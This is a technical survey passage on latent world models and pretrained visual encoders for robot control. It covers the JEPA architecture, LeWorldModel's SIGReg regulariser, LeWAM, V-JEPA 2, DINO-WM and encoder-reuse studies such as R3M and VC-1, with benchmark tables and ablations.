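A JEPA encodes the current observation and the next one, and a predictor tries to produce the second representation from the first. According to Meta AI, the encoder can handle uncertainty by dropping whatever is hard to predict, or the predictor can handle it by taking an extra input, a latent variable whose values stand for different possible futures. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) compared this with physics, where researchers look for the few state variables that make prediction possible. For example, an astronomer predicts a planet's path from its position and velocity and ignores its weather.

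*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) breaks the idea into two hypotheses: that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation than in raw observations, and that training for predictability produces meaningful representations. The second is more doubtful, because predictable things aren't always relevant. Leaves are neither predictable nor relevant, but a pedestrian who may step off the kerb is hard to predict and matters a great deal, while the paintwork of a parked lorry is easy to predict and doesn't matter. LeCun's latent variable is meant to handle cases like the pedestrian, but the JEPAs described below don't use one when they predict the effects of an action. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a variant that predicts a range of futures, which its developers have so far studied only in theory and toy experiments.

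LeCun has widened the argument since 2022. According to a summary of his 2025 and 2026 talks in the interview archive CEO Interviews, he considers language models useful for writing code and finding information, but unable to predict the consequences of their actions in the messy physical world. He sees JEPA-style world models as more promising, and also points to how much infants learn by watching.

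### Why the objective invites collapse

A model that predicts images has a fixed target, the next frame the camera recorded. A JEPA's encoder produces the target as well as the input, so training can reduce the error by making the target trivial. For example, if the encoder and predictor both output 192 zeros for every frame, the prediction error is zero but the representation contains no information about the frame. This is called representation collapse, and a JEPA trained on prediction error alone tends towards it.

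Researchers have tried several remedies. Contrastive methods also show the model pairs of observations that don't belong together and penalise it for matching them, but according to Meta AI this is impractical when representations have many dimensions. VICReg, which LeCun favoured in 2022, keeps the variance of each number in the representation above a threshold and makes the numbers as independent as possible. PLDM, an earlier JEPA for control, builds on VICReg and has seven loss terms, six of them with weights that need tuning. Another approach computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and lets no corrections flow through that copy. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it doesn't, in general, minimise any well-defined objective. DINO-WM avoids the problem by freezing an encoder that other researchers had already trained on images. Ivashkov and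 colleagues trained their encoder partly to identify actions, which also helps because a constant code can't reveal which action the agent took.

### LeWorldModel step by step

*LeWorldModel* (March 2026) reduced the remedy to a single extra term. Maes and colleagues train it on recordings of frames and actions, with no reward and no pretrained parts. Each frame is a colour image of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A small transformer with about 5 million weights divides it into patches and summarises them in one vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers. A second transformer, with about 10 million weights, reads the codes of up to three recent frames and a block of five actions, and predicts the code of the frame that follows:

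$$\hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is the collection of codes in a training batch, and $\lambda$, normally 0.1, sets how much the second term counts. SIGReg penalises the codes for departing from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg works through one-dimensional views of it:

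1. It draws 1,024 random directions in the 192-dimensional space.
2. It projects every code onto each direction, which gives one number $h_n$ per code.
3. For each direction, it measures how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution with the Epps–Pulley statistic:

$$T = \int w(t)\,\Big|\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e^{ith_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt$$

4. It averages $T$ over all the directions.

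The sum inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, which captures the whole shape of their distribution. For a standard normal distribution it equals $e^{-t^2/2}$. The weight $w(t)$ is larger for small $t$. If the encoder collapses so that every $h_n$ is 0, the sum equals 1 at every $t$. The gap is then 0.39 at $t = 1$ and 0.86 at $t = 2$, so collapse incurs a large penalty. One-dimensional projections are enough because, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projections on all directions are standard normal, the whole cloud is an isotropic Gaussian.

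The regulariser holds the variance of each number in the code near 1. If one of those numbers records the jitter of the leaves, which is new in every frame, the predictor can do no better than guess the average, so that number adds about 1 to the prediction error. A number that records the car's position adds almost nothing. Training therefore fills the code with things that can be predicted, as LeCun intended.

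The same arithmetic shows a weakness. Suppose the colour of the sky differs between recordings but stays constant within each one. A number that records this colour has the required variance and can be predicted without error, so training favours keeping it. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, a follow-up to *LeWorldModel*, warn that JEPAs can favour distractions that persist over time. Maes and colleagues saw signs of this early in training, when images decoded from the codes mainly showed the slow-changing features of the scene.

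The Gaussian target has some theoretical support. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that training that combines prediction with this regulariser recovers the world's underlying variables, up to a linear transformation, in a broad class of worlds where those variables follow unchanging rules with added random noise. But in *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues argue that a Gaussian favours dense codes, in which nearly every entry is nonzero for every input, and propose a target that allows many entries to be zero.

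The SIGReg regulariser also pushes up the representation's effective dimension, because a perfect isotropic Gaussian in 192 dimensions needs 183 directions to explain 95% of its variance. Fu and colleagues measured the effective rank of *LeWorldModel*'s codes, a related count that gives weak directions less weight, and found 94 to 111 on four tasks. The representation is compact in vector length and number of tokens, but not in effective dimension. Maes and colleagues also found that performance fell when the vector had fewer than about 184 numbers. That is far more than the one to 24 numbers that sufficed in many of Todorov and Sabatelli's tests, although their agents learned from reward.

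### Planning towards a picture

*LeWorldModel* has no policy. A person gives it a picture of the desired outcome, and it searches for actions whose predicted result has a similar code. With $z_g$ as the code of the goal picture and $\hat z_H$ as the predicted code at the end of a plan, the cost to minimise is

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

The search uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random action sequences of 25 time steps each, and the predictor computes where each one leads. The search keeps the 30 sequences that score best, centres the next 300 draws on them, and continues for up to 30 rounds. The agent carries out the resulting plan, looks at the new frame and plans again. The predictor may evaluate 9,000 sequences for one plan without producing an image, and the whole search takes less than a second. DINO-WM, which uses far more tokens per frame, took 48 times as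 long.

### Results on four tasks

Maes and colleagues trained each model on thousands of recorded episodes of one task. They then took the start and the goal from a single recording, typically 25 steps apart. They used the block-pushing task Push-T; OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube; Two-Room, in which a dot passes through a door to reach a target; and Reacher, in which a two-joint arm moves to a given pose.

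| Task | Result | Explanation that Maes and colleagues offer |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | LeWorldModel 96%, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% | The code captures the quantities the task needs |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel ahead of both | |
| OGBench-Cube | DINO-WM slightly ahead of LeWorldModel | Richer 3D images make an encoder harder to train from scratch |
| Two-Room | PLDM and DINO-WM ahead of LeWorldModel | The task has too few dimensions to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian |

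*LeWorldModel*'s weaker performance on Two-Room is the most informative result because the task is the simplest. A dot's position is two numbers, and no encoder can spread two numbers evenly over 192 independent directions. However, Maes and colleagues found evidence that the representation doesn't suffer, since a linear formula recovers the dot's position as accurately from *LeWorldModel*'s code as from PLDM's. They suggest that the fault may lie in the predictor or the search, but don't investigate further.

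The Cube result means less than it seems to. The original test counts a success whenever the cube ends within 4 centimetres of its goal position, and in many recordings the cube barely moves in 25 steps. Fu and colleagues found that a robot that did nothing passed 42.7% of the time. Also requiring the gripper to be in the right place cut that to 2.7%.

In a further experiment that bears directly on LeCun's argument, Maes and colleagues added a decoder and an image-reconstruction loss to the same model and trained it again on Push-T. Success fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that reconstruction makes the encoder store visual details that are useless for control. The experiment covers only one task, and the spread between training runs with the decoder was about 8 points, but the comparison is clean because the rest of the model stayed the same.

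### What the codes hold

Maes and colleagues tested what information survives compression by training probes, which are small formulas that estimate a known physical quantity from the frozen code. The table gives the correlation between the true value and the best linear estimate, where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: position of the pusher | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
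| Push-T: position of the block | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Push-T: angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| Cube: position of the cube | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Cube: opening of the gripper | 0.938 | 0.876 | 0.943 |
| Cube: heading of the gripper | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.828 |
| Cube: speed of the arm's joints | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.763 |
| Cube: heading of the cube | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.176 |

*LeWorldModel*'s representation captures positions very well, but in the 3D task linear probes recover almost nothing about headings from it. Non-linear probes recovered a little more, with correlations of 0.21 for the gripper's heading and 0.16 for the cube's. An agent that has to turn a key or line up a screwdriver could not plan with such a representation. DINO-WM does much better on the gripper's heading and the joints' speed, and Maes and colleagues attribute this to its encoder's training on about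 124 million varied images.

They also tested whether the model detects impossible events, using a method from studies of infants. The model's prediction error jumped in all three environments when they moved an object instantly to a random place. When they changed an object's colour mid-recording, the error rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant. LeCun wants models to ignore appearance in this way, which suits pushing blocks but not reading traffic lights.

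### LeWAM: adding a policy

Random search works poorly when success depends on touching an object. If none of the 300 sampled plans makes contact with the tool, the tool doesn't move in any predicted future, and the distance to the goal does little to distinguish better plans from worse ones. Longer plans make this worse, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

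Fu and colleagues therefore trained a policy inside the same network. *LeWAM* (October 2026) has about 17 million weights and again uses a 192-number code, but its encoder learns from three signals at once: the error in the predicted next code, the Gaussian regulariser, and an error in predicting the recorded actions. For the last of these they use flow matching. The algorithm mixes a recorded action sequence $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

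$$A^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,A$$

with $s$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real actions. Following the predicted directions from fresh noise then gives a plausible plan, and different noise gives a different plan. Where a wall has two doors, the policy can propose either. A version that predicted one average action drove into the wall in some runs.

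To plan, *LeWAM* samples a handful of action sequences from this policy, adjusts each by five steps of gradient descent on the distance to the goal, and keeps the best. It makes about 52 plans a second, compared with 1.6 for *LeWorldModel*.

On contact-rich tasks, average success rose from 28.6% with *LeWorldModel* to 89.7%. In one of them, Transport, in which two arms hand over an object, it rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. For long-horizon tasks, Fu and colleagues kept the same trained models and moved the goal further along the recording:

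| Task | LeWorldModel, goal 25 steps away | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 68.7% | 94.7% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Cube | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Scene (drawer, window, buttons and cube) | 44.7% | 82.7% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Puzzle (pressing buttons in the right order) | 10.0% | 74.0% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Average | 55.9% | 87.9% | 10.9% | 46.2% |

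Prediction accounts for only part of these large gains. Several of the datasets consist of expert demonstrations, which *LeWAM* can imitate, whereas *LeWorldModel* uses them only to learn what actions do. On the four tasks in the table, with goals 25 steps away, *LeWAM*'s policy reached 86.7% without planning and 91.5% with it. The prediction loss may also have improved the encoder, but Fu and colleagues' ablations all keep that loss, so they don't measure this effect.

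The action signal changed the representation. When Fu and colleagues trained *LeWorldModel* on Push-T without its regulariser, the code collapsed and linear probes recovered nothing, but *LeWAM* trained without it still encoded the block's state, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.88. To test the world model separately, they removed the policy and planned by random search. *LeWAM*'s model did better than *LeWorldModel* on Cube (86.0% against 63.8%) and worse on Push-T (84.0% against 92.4%).

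Results on a physical robot arm were more modest. With 13 to 34 minutes of recorded demonstrations per task, *LeWAM* succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, while Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method with no world model, succeeded in 35. *LeWAM* acted directly from its policy in these trials, so the world model contributed only during training. Fu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and left unfamiliar objects and camera angles to future work.

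### V-JEPA 2: unseen rooms and a very large code

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) sought generality by first training an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions. The network learns to predict the representations of hidden parts of a clip. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets to prevent collapse.

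The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans much as *LeWorldModel* does, by searching for actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to that of a goal image.

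Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, without collecting new recordings there. They compared it with Octo, a policy that other researchers had trained on more than a million robot recordings, after training Octo further on the same robot dataset. The figures below are averages over both laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
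|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Although the rooms were new, the researchers helped the robot with picking and placing by supplying three goal pictures (the grasp, the approach and the final position) and switching between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked well, because the model has to infer from the image alone which way the arm will move, and the arm's base is often out of view.

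V-JEPA 2 has a very large latent state, although it is sometimes cited as a success for compact world models. Its encoder turns each 256×256 colour frame, which has 196,608 numbers, into a 16×16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, or 360,448 in all. The representation is 1.8 times as long as the image and nearly 1,900 times as long as *LeWorldModel*'s. Like the smaller models, V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead of pixels, so its results can support LeCun's case against predicting pixels but not the case for small codes.

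The most direct test of this case compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to the same robot data and had it plan in the same way. In ten trials per task in one laboratory, Cosmos reached the target position 80% of the time. Both models grasped the box in 20% of trials, but Cosmos never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates.

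### The reply from image-generating models

Cosmos was a weak baseline. Assran and colleagues wrote that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to control a robot with it, and they had to change its training settings to make it respond properly. Video-based models have since become much faster. Many developers now build world-action models, which learn to predict video and actions together. According to Fu and colleagues, one of these, Fast-WAM, learns to predict video during training but doesn't generate video when it acts. *Long-WAM* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM responds in 0.24 seconds and succeeds in 91.8% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated robot benchmark. Long-WAM, a newer world-action model, responds in 0.11 seconds and succeeds in 93.5%. When a physical robot picked objects off a conveyor belt, Long-WAM grasped 90% of them at the highest speed and Fast-WAM grasped none.

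These models choose actions directly instead of searching through hundreds of predicted futures, so their response times can't be compared fairly with V-JEPA 2-AC's, but they still weaken the argument from speed. Fast-WAM's design also partly supports LeCun, since it assumes that generated images are useful for training but unnecessary when choosing an action.

The argument from blur is also dated. As Dawid and LeCun noted, it applies only to models that make a single prediction. Current video generators sample one sharp future from the many possible ones, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 mixture model did for codes. Image generators now seldom add extra fingers to human hands, the kind of error that Meta AI attributed in 2023 to generative models attending to irrelevant detail.

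Builders of image-generating models can also argue that pixels are the safer target. A model that must reconstruct each frame can't succeed by giving every frame the same representation, and nobody has to decide in advance which details matter. The 2024 paper on DIAMOND, an agent that learns inside a model that generates game frames, makes this claim in its subtitle, "Visual Details Matter in Atari". Hafner and colleagues' finding that DreamerV3 learned mostly from image reconstruction also supports predicting pixels. It doesn't contradict the Push-T result of Maes and colleagues, because Hafner's team removed reconstruction without replacing it with a regulariser such as SIGReg, so they mainly compared reconstruction with learning from reward.

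Pixel losses and representation losses can both miss information about small objects. A pixel loss can neglect the objects themselves, as in Pong. A representation loss weights details by how predictable they are, and the representation in *LeWorldModel* lost the gripper's heading.

Another advantage of predicting images is that the model can be used to train or test any robot policy that takes camera pictures as input, whoever built the policy. Maes and colleagues note that researchers already use video models to evaluate robot policies. *LeWorldModel* predicts lists of 192 numbers that only its own encoder defines, so another team's camera-based policy could use them only after someone had trained a decoder to turn them back into images.

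## The case for reusing pretrained perception across tasks

Maes and colleagues trained a new encoder for every task, whereas Assran and colleagues trained one encoder on a million hours of video and reused it on a robot. The argument for reuse is older than either project and doesn't depend on having a world model. Much of what an encoder has to learn is the same in every kitchen and workshop, such as where one object ends and the next begins or what a cup looks like from the side. An engineer could therefore train one encoder on large collections of pictures and video, and each new skill would need data only for a small policy.

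Reusing pretrained perception is attractive because robot data takes a lot of time and equipment to collect. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, a survey of 232 works, give the example of RT-1, a robot policy whose developers needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations. Ego4D, by contrast, contains more than 3,500 hours of first-person video of people cooking, tidying and assembling things, filmed in over 70 locations without robots.

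A world model of a single environment, such as DreamerV3's, learns what the agent's actions do, but only in that environment, and Lu and colleagues found that even there a different policy could not rely on such models. An encoder pretrained on other people's images covers far more of the visual world, but those images come without any record of a robot's actions, so it can't learn from them what happens when a gripper closes. The policy, or a dynamics model trained later, has to learn that from the task's own data. Reuse therefore helps if perception is the part that takes the most data to learn, as suggested by the gap that Yarats and colleagues measured between learning from images and learning from true states.

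### What each objective makes an encoder keep

When an encoder is trained without reward, its training objective determines which details it keeps. The common objectives preserve quite different details.

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains an encoder to give the copies similar codes and other images different ones. The encoder keeps features that identify the image despite the alterations, and can drop features that the alterations change. Training with colour shifts helps an encoder recognise a car of any colour, but can discard the colour information an agent needs to stack a red block on a green one. Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, tested this by training MoCo, a contrastive method, with one kind of alteration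 at a time. Colour shifts alone gave clearly worse control in three of four groups of tasks. Crops alone gave the best average, better than the full set of alterations used for image recognition. CLIP, another contrastive encoder, is trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, so its codes favour what people mention in captions.

Masked reconstruction hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing parts. In the usual version, the masked autoencoder, the encoder sees a random quarter of the image's patches and a decoder rebuilds the whole image. To fill the gaps, the encoder has to learn how the parts of objects and scenes fit together, so it keeps layout and fine detail. As with the image-predicting world models, the fixed target prevents collapse, but the training objective gives background such as wallpaper as much weight as an object the task depends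 on, such as a cup.

Both objectives work on still pictures. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, wanted an encoder that also captures change over time, so they trained on Ego4D clips with a time-contrastive loss. The algorithm takes three frames from a clip in order, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and a frame from another clip, and minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i,z_j)} + e^{S(z_i,z_k)} + e^{S(z_i,z_{\text{other}})}}$$

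where $S$ is minus the distance between two codes. If frame $i$ lies at distance 1 from $j$, 2 from $k$ and 3 from the frame of the other clip, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the encoder gives every frame the same code, all the distances are zero, the fraction is one third and the loss rises to 1.10, so collapse doesn't pay. The frame $k$ matters most for control. It usually shares its background with $i$ and $j$, so the encoder can separate it from them only by representing what moved.

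Nair and colleagues added two more terms. The first uses Ego4D's short descriptions of what the person is doing. A small network learns to score how far a pair of frames has progressed towards a description such as "putting the apple on the plate". The score must rise during the clip and be higher for the right description than for a wrong one, which pushes the encoder to represent the objects that people name. The second term penalises large entries in the code, to make it sparse and therefore more compact. A policy that imitates a few demonstrations soon drifts into states that the demonstrations don't cover, and Nair and colleagues expected fewer effective dimensions to reduce this drift.

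### One frozen encoder for many kinds of task

Parisi and colleagues ran the first large test of reuse. They took encoders that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, froze them, and trained policies on top by imitation in four simulated domains. An agent walked through scans of real homes to the place shown in a target picture, simple jointed figures ran and balanced, a hand with 28 degrees of freedom turned a pen, and a robot arm opened cupboards in a kitchen. The navigation policies had 50,000 demonstrations and the others had between 25 and 100 per task. For comparison, they also trained the same policies on the true state supplied by the simulator.

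Every pretrained encoder beat an encoder trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. MoCo matched the true state in navigation, but no off-the-shelf encoder did so in the other three domains. One suspected cause was the visual difference between photographs and simulators. However, pretraining on images from the simulators did not help, and in the three domains with simulated physics it did worse than pretraining on ImageNet. The problem was partly the image augmentations used in pretraining and partly the choice of layer from which features were taken. An image network's last layer summarises what is in the picture, which suits navigation, while its earlier layers keep the exact positions needed to control a hand. A single frozen MoCo encoder, trained with crops as the only augmentation and using the combined features of its last three layers, matched the true state in all four domains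 and beat it in the kitchen domain.

That is the strongest early evidence for reuse, but the features are not compact. The true state in the navigation task has 12 numbers, while the last layer of the ResNet-50 network that MoCo uses outputs 2,048 per image, and joining three layers of that size gives 6,144. The tests also used the same homes and robot bodies as the demonstrations, so they don't measure how well the encoders work in new surroundings.

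Nair and colleagues compared a frozen R3M encoder with other encoders on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, viewed from several camera angles. R3M averaged about 62% success, more than 10 points above the best earlier encoder and more than 20 above training from scratch. The team also trained a real robot arm on five household tasks in a graduate student's cluttered flat, using 20 demonstrations per task. The arm succeeded in 56% of trials with R3M and 24% with CLIP. The difference was small for closing a drawer (80% with R3M and 70% with CLIP) and larger for folding a towel, which succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with R3M and in none with CLIP.

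R3M's ablations test the case for compactness. Removing the language term lowered average success in simulation from 62.4% to 53.2%. Removing the sparsity penalty lowered it only to 59.4%, and slightly raised success with the robot hand, where the policies had more demonstrations. A sparse code can also have a high effective dimension, because each image may use only a few entries while different images use different ones. The ablations suggest that the penalty helps slightly when demonstrations are very scarce, but much more of R3M's advantage came from language.

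Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, tested whether any single encoder performs best on every task. They ran existing encoders, frozen, on 17 tasks from seven benchmarks. They also trained their own, VC-1, by masked reconstruction on 5.6 million frames from first-person video, videos of house interiors and ImageNet. The table gives average scores out of 100, mostly success rates. MVP is an earlier encoder, also trained by masked reconstruction.

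| Benchmark | From scratch | R3M | CLIP | MVP (large) | VC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit (robot hand) | 44.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 59.3 |
| MetaWorld (table-top arm) | 49.9 | 96.0 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| DMControl (simple figures) | 43.5 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| TriFinger (three-fingered robot) | 56.1 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| ObjectNav (find a named object) | 28.5 | 22.7 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 60.3 |
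| ImageNav (find a pictured place) | 62.5 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| Mobile Pick (drive up and pick up) | 47.6 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 65.4 | 63.2 |
| Average | 47.4 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 |

No encoder is best on every benchmark. VC-1 has the highest average, 1.2 points above MVP, and beats training from scratch on all seven benchmarks, but it ranks first on only two. R3M leads on the first three benchmarks but does worse than training from scratch on all three that involve moving through a building. He and Xu call this negative transfer, meaning that an agent with reused knowledge does worse than one trained from scratch on the same amount of task data. R3M learned from videos of people working with their hands, which may explain the pattern, although it also uses a different type of network from MVP and VC-1.

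Encoder rankings also change with the policy learning method. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control...* (2023) compared 14 pretrained encoders and found that their performance depended heavily on the method, so an encoder that does well in imitation learning may do less well in reinforcement learning. The baseline matters too. He and Xu cite studies in which a carefully tuned policy, trained only on the task's own data, matched the pretrained encoders.

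Developers have since tried to merge the specialised encoders. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, trains one network to reproduce the features of several encoders with different strengths, such as recognising categories, locating objects precisely and guiding robots. It then transfers the merged features to a second network that runs faster on large images. Doing both steps at once gave worse features. The merged network had the best aggregate score in robot learning among the encoders compared, though this is again an average.

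### Which pictures, and how many

Reuse may work because large image collections cover so much of the world. Majumdar and colleagues found that more images help only on average, and that variety matters more than quantity. Adding videos of house interiors to Ego4D raised their larger network's average score by 3.6 points. Adding about 750,000 more frames of people handling objects, which Ego4D already has in abundance, changed it by 0.1. Then adding ImageNet's still photographs raised it by 1.5.

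In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) held the number of images fixed to isolate the effect of their content. They drew a million images from each of five collections, trained the same masked autoencoder on each set, and fine-tuned it on up to 50 demonstrations per task. The tests included 13 simulated tasks and three on a physical arm: stacking blocks, pouring almonds from an unfamiliar cup into an unfamiliar bowl, and putting an unfamiliar object in a toaster.

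| Source of the million images | Simulated tasks | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics (YouTube clips of human actions) | 69% | 44% |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | 72% | 41% |
| 100 Days of Hands (YouTube clips of hands) | 67% | 38% |
| RoboNet (robots in laboratories) | 65% | 30% |
| Ego4D (first-person video) | 74% | 28% |
| No pretraining | 38% | 0% |

Researchers had assumed that first-person video suited robots best, but it came first in simulation and last of the five on the physical robot. This explains an apparent conflict with Nair and colleagues, who trained MoCo on ImageNet and on the first-person video in Ego4D, and found Ego4D better in the simulated kitchen (42% against 34%). Dasari and colleagues found the same in that kitchen, and the order reversed only when they tested on the real arm. They conclude that common simulated benchmarks are a poor guide to real performance.

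Each average for the physical robot carries a standard error of about 7 points, so the order of the five collections is uncertain, but the gap between any pretraining and none is not in doubt. An encoder trained on a million images drawn equally from all five collections scored 41%, and so did one trained on two million. Replacing the second million with images of hands raised the score to 60%. That gain is about twice its standard error, but it may be partly luck because this was the best of five mixtures the researchers tried. It fits the finding of Majumdar and colleagues that the choice of images matters more than the number.

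### Freezing the encoder or adapting it

A frozen encoder lets every task use the same weights, but no task has shaped its features. Majumdar and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance by adapting VC-1 in two ways. For the first column of adapted scores below, they let policy training change the encoder's weights. For the second, they continued masked reconstruction on frames from the task, froze the encoder and then trained the policy.

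| Benchmark | Frozen | Fine-tuned with the policy | More reconstruction, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | 59.3 | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| MetaWorld | 88.8 | 22.7 | 96.0 |
| DMControl | 66.9 | 6.7 | 80.9 |
| TriFinger | 71.7 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| ObjectNav | 60.3 | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| ImageNav | 70.3 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
| Mobile Pick | 63.2 | 74.0 | 62.4 |

The top four benchmarks have only a few demonstrations, at most 50,000 frames, and Majumdar and colleagues think the encoder, which has 307 million weights, overfitted. The bottom three have plenty of data, and fine-tuning gained 7 to 11 points on them. Overfitting isn't inevitable with so little data, since Dasari and colleagues fine-tuned all their encoders on 50 or fewer demonstrations and reported that simple precautions, such as randomly switching off units during training, helped a great deal on the real robot.

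One control run weakens the case for large image collections. Majumdar and colleagues trained a model from random weights by masked reconstruction, using only each task's own frames. It scored 77.6 on DMControl and 80.4 on TriFinger, almost as good as VC-1 after the same training on task frames. On Adroit it scored only 47.3 against VC-1's 72.0, and it fell far behind on the navigation tasks. The 5.6 million outside frames therefore helped much more in visually rich scenes than in plain ones.

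A newer approach keeps the encoder frozen and adapts its input. In *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion Models in Robotic Control*, Shin, Heo and colleagues (2025) take features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that accepts a text prompt. Written descriptions of the scene improved performance on a button-pressing task but reduced it on a task with a running cheetah-like figure, because the generator could not match the words to the right parts of a simulated image. They therefore replaced the words with lists of numbers trained along with the policy, some shared by all frames of a task and some computed from each frame. This outperformed VC-1 in simulation. Fully fine-tuning the generator cut success by over 80% compared with leaving it frozen. With this method, each new task adds a small set of prompts instead of another copy of the encoder.

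### Planning with frozen features

All of these systems put a policy on top of the encoder that serves the task it was trained for. *DINO-WM* (2024) replaces the policy with a world model. It starts from DINOv2, Meta AI's image encoder, which was trained without labels, and keeps a separate feature vector for each patch of the image. The DINOv2 weights stay frozen, so the features can't collapse. A predictor then learns from recordings of one environment, with no reward, to predict the next frame's features from those of recent frames and the actions taken. The agent plans towards a picture of the goal, as *LeWorldModel* later did, so changing the picture changes the goal. The experiments include block-pushing and maze runs in which the agent starts from the same position and plans towards several goals with no further training. The system can therefore reuse the encoder across environments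 and, within an environment, the predictor across goals.

The researchers tested DINO-WM's planning in six simulated environments. The two best rival models were DreamerV3 and a version of DINO-WM that replaced the patch features with DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image. In the later comparison by Maes and colleagues, DINO-WM beat *LeWorldModel* on two of the four tasks.

Using DINOv2 features gives DINO-WM a large latent state and makes planning slow. The smallest DINOv2 network produces 384 numbers per patch, so a frame of roughly 200 patches takes about 77,000 numbers, half as many as the 224×224 image contains. Like V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM therefore supports reusing perception and predicting features instead of pixels, but provides little evidence for using small latent states.

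### Reusing behaviour as well as perception

A pretrained encoder helps an agent perceive a new task, but the agent must still learn what to do. He and Xu distinguish five things that a robot can carry from one setting to another: data, representations, policy weights, environment models, and the instructions or goals that steer a fixed model. Work published in 2026 tests the reuse of behaviour in two quite different ways.

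*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; work completed in June 2021) starts from the problem that a behaviour learned in one task's states can't run in another task, because the states differ. Unlocking a door hardly depends on the door's colour or the key's shape, so a reusable skill needs a description of the situation that leaves these out. The paper proposes describing each situation by predicted outcomes, which are compact facts about the environment that bear on reward and mean the same thing in every task. Two situations count as the same if the agent expects the same actions to lead to the same outcomes.

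An abstraction can discard information the agent needs. Vereecken and colleagues illustrate this with a five-state example, in which an abstraction merges two states even though the same action earns a reward of 1 in one and nothing in the other. The agent can then predict the action's result only by remembering how it got there. Merging states by their predicted outcomes is meant to avoid this. They prove that such an abstraction permits optimal transfer between tasks in which a fixed sequence of actions does as well as a policy that reacts to each state. However, transfer works only in the abstract situations that the two tasks share, which can be a small part of either task. They therefore use demonstrations to learn skills, each a short policy that takes the predicted outcomes as input. In a new task, the agent reuses the skills and the abstraction, and has to learn only when to use each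 skill. They report considerably faster learning in unseen tasks. Their theory assumes a discrete set of states, so a robot with a camera would still need an encoder to supply the outcomes.

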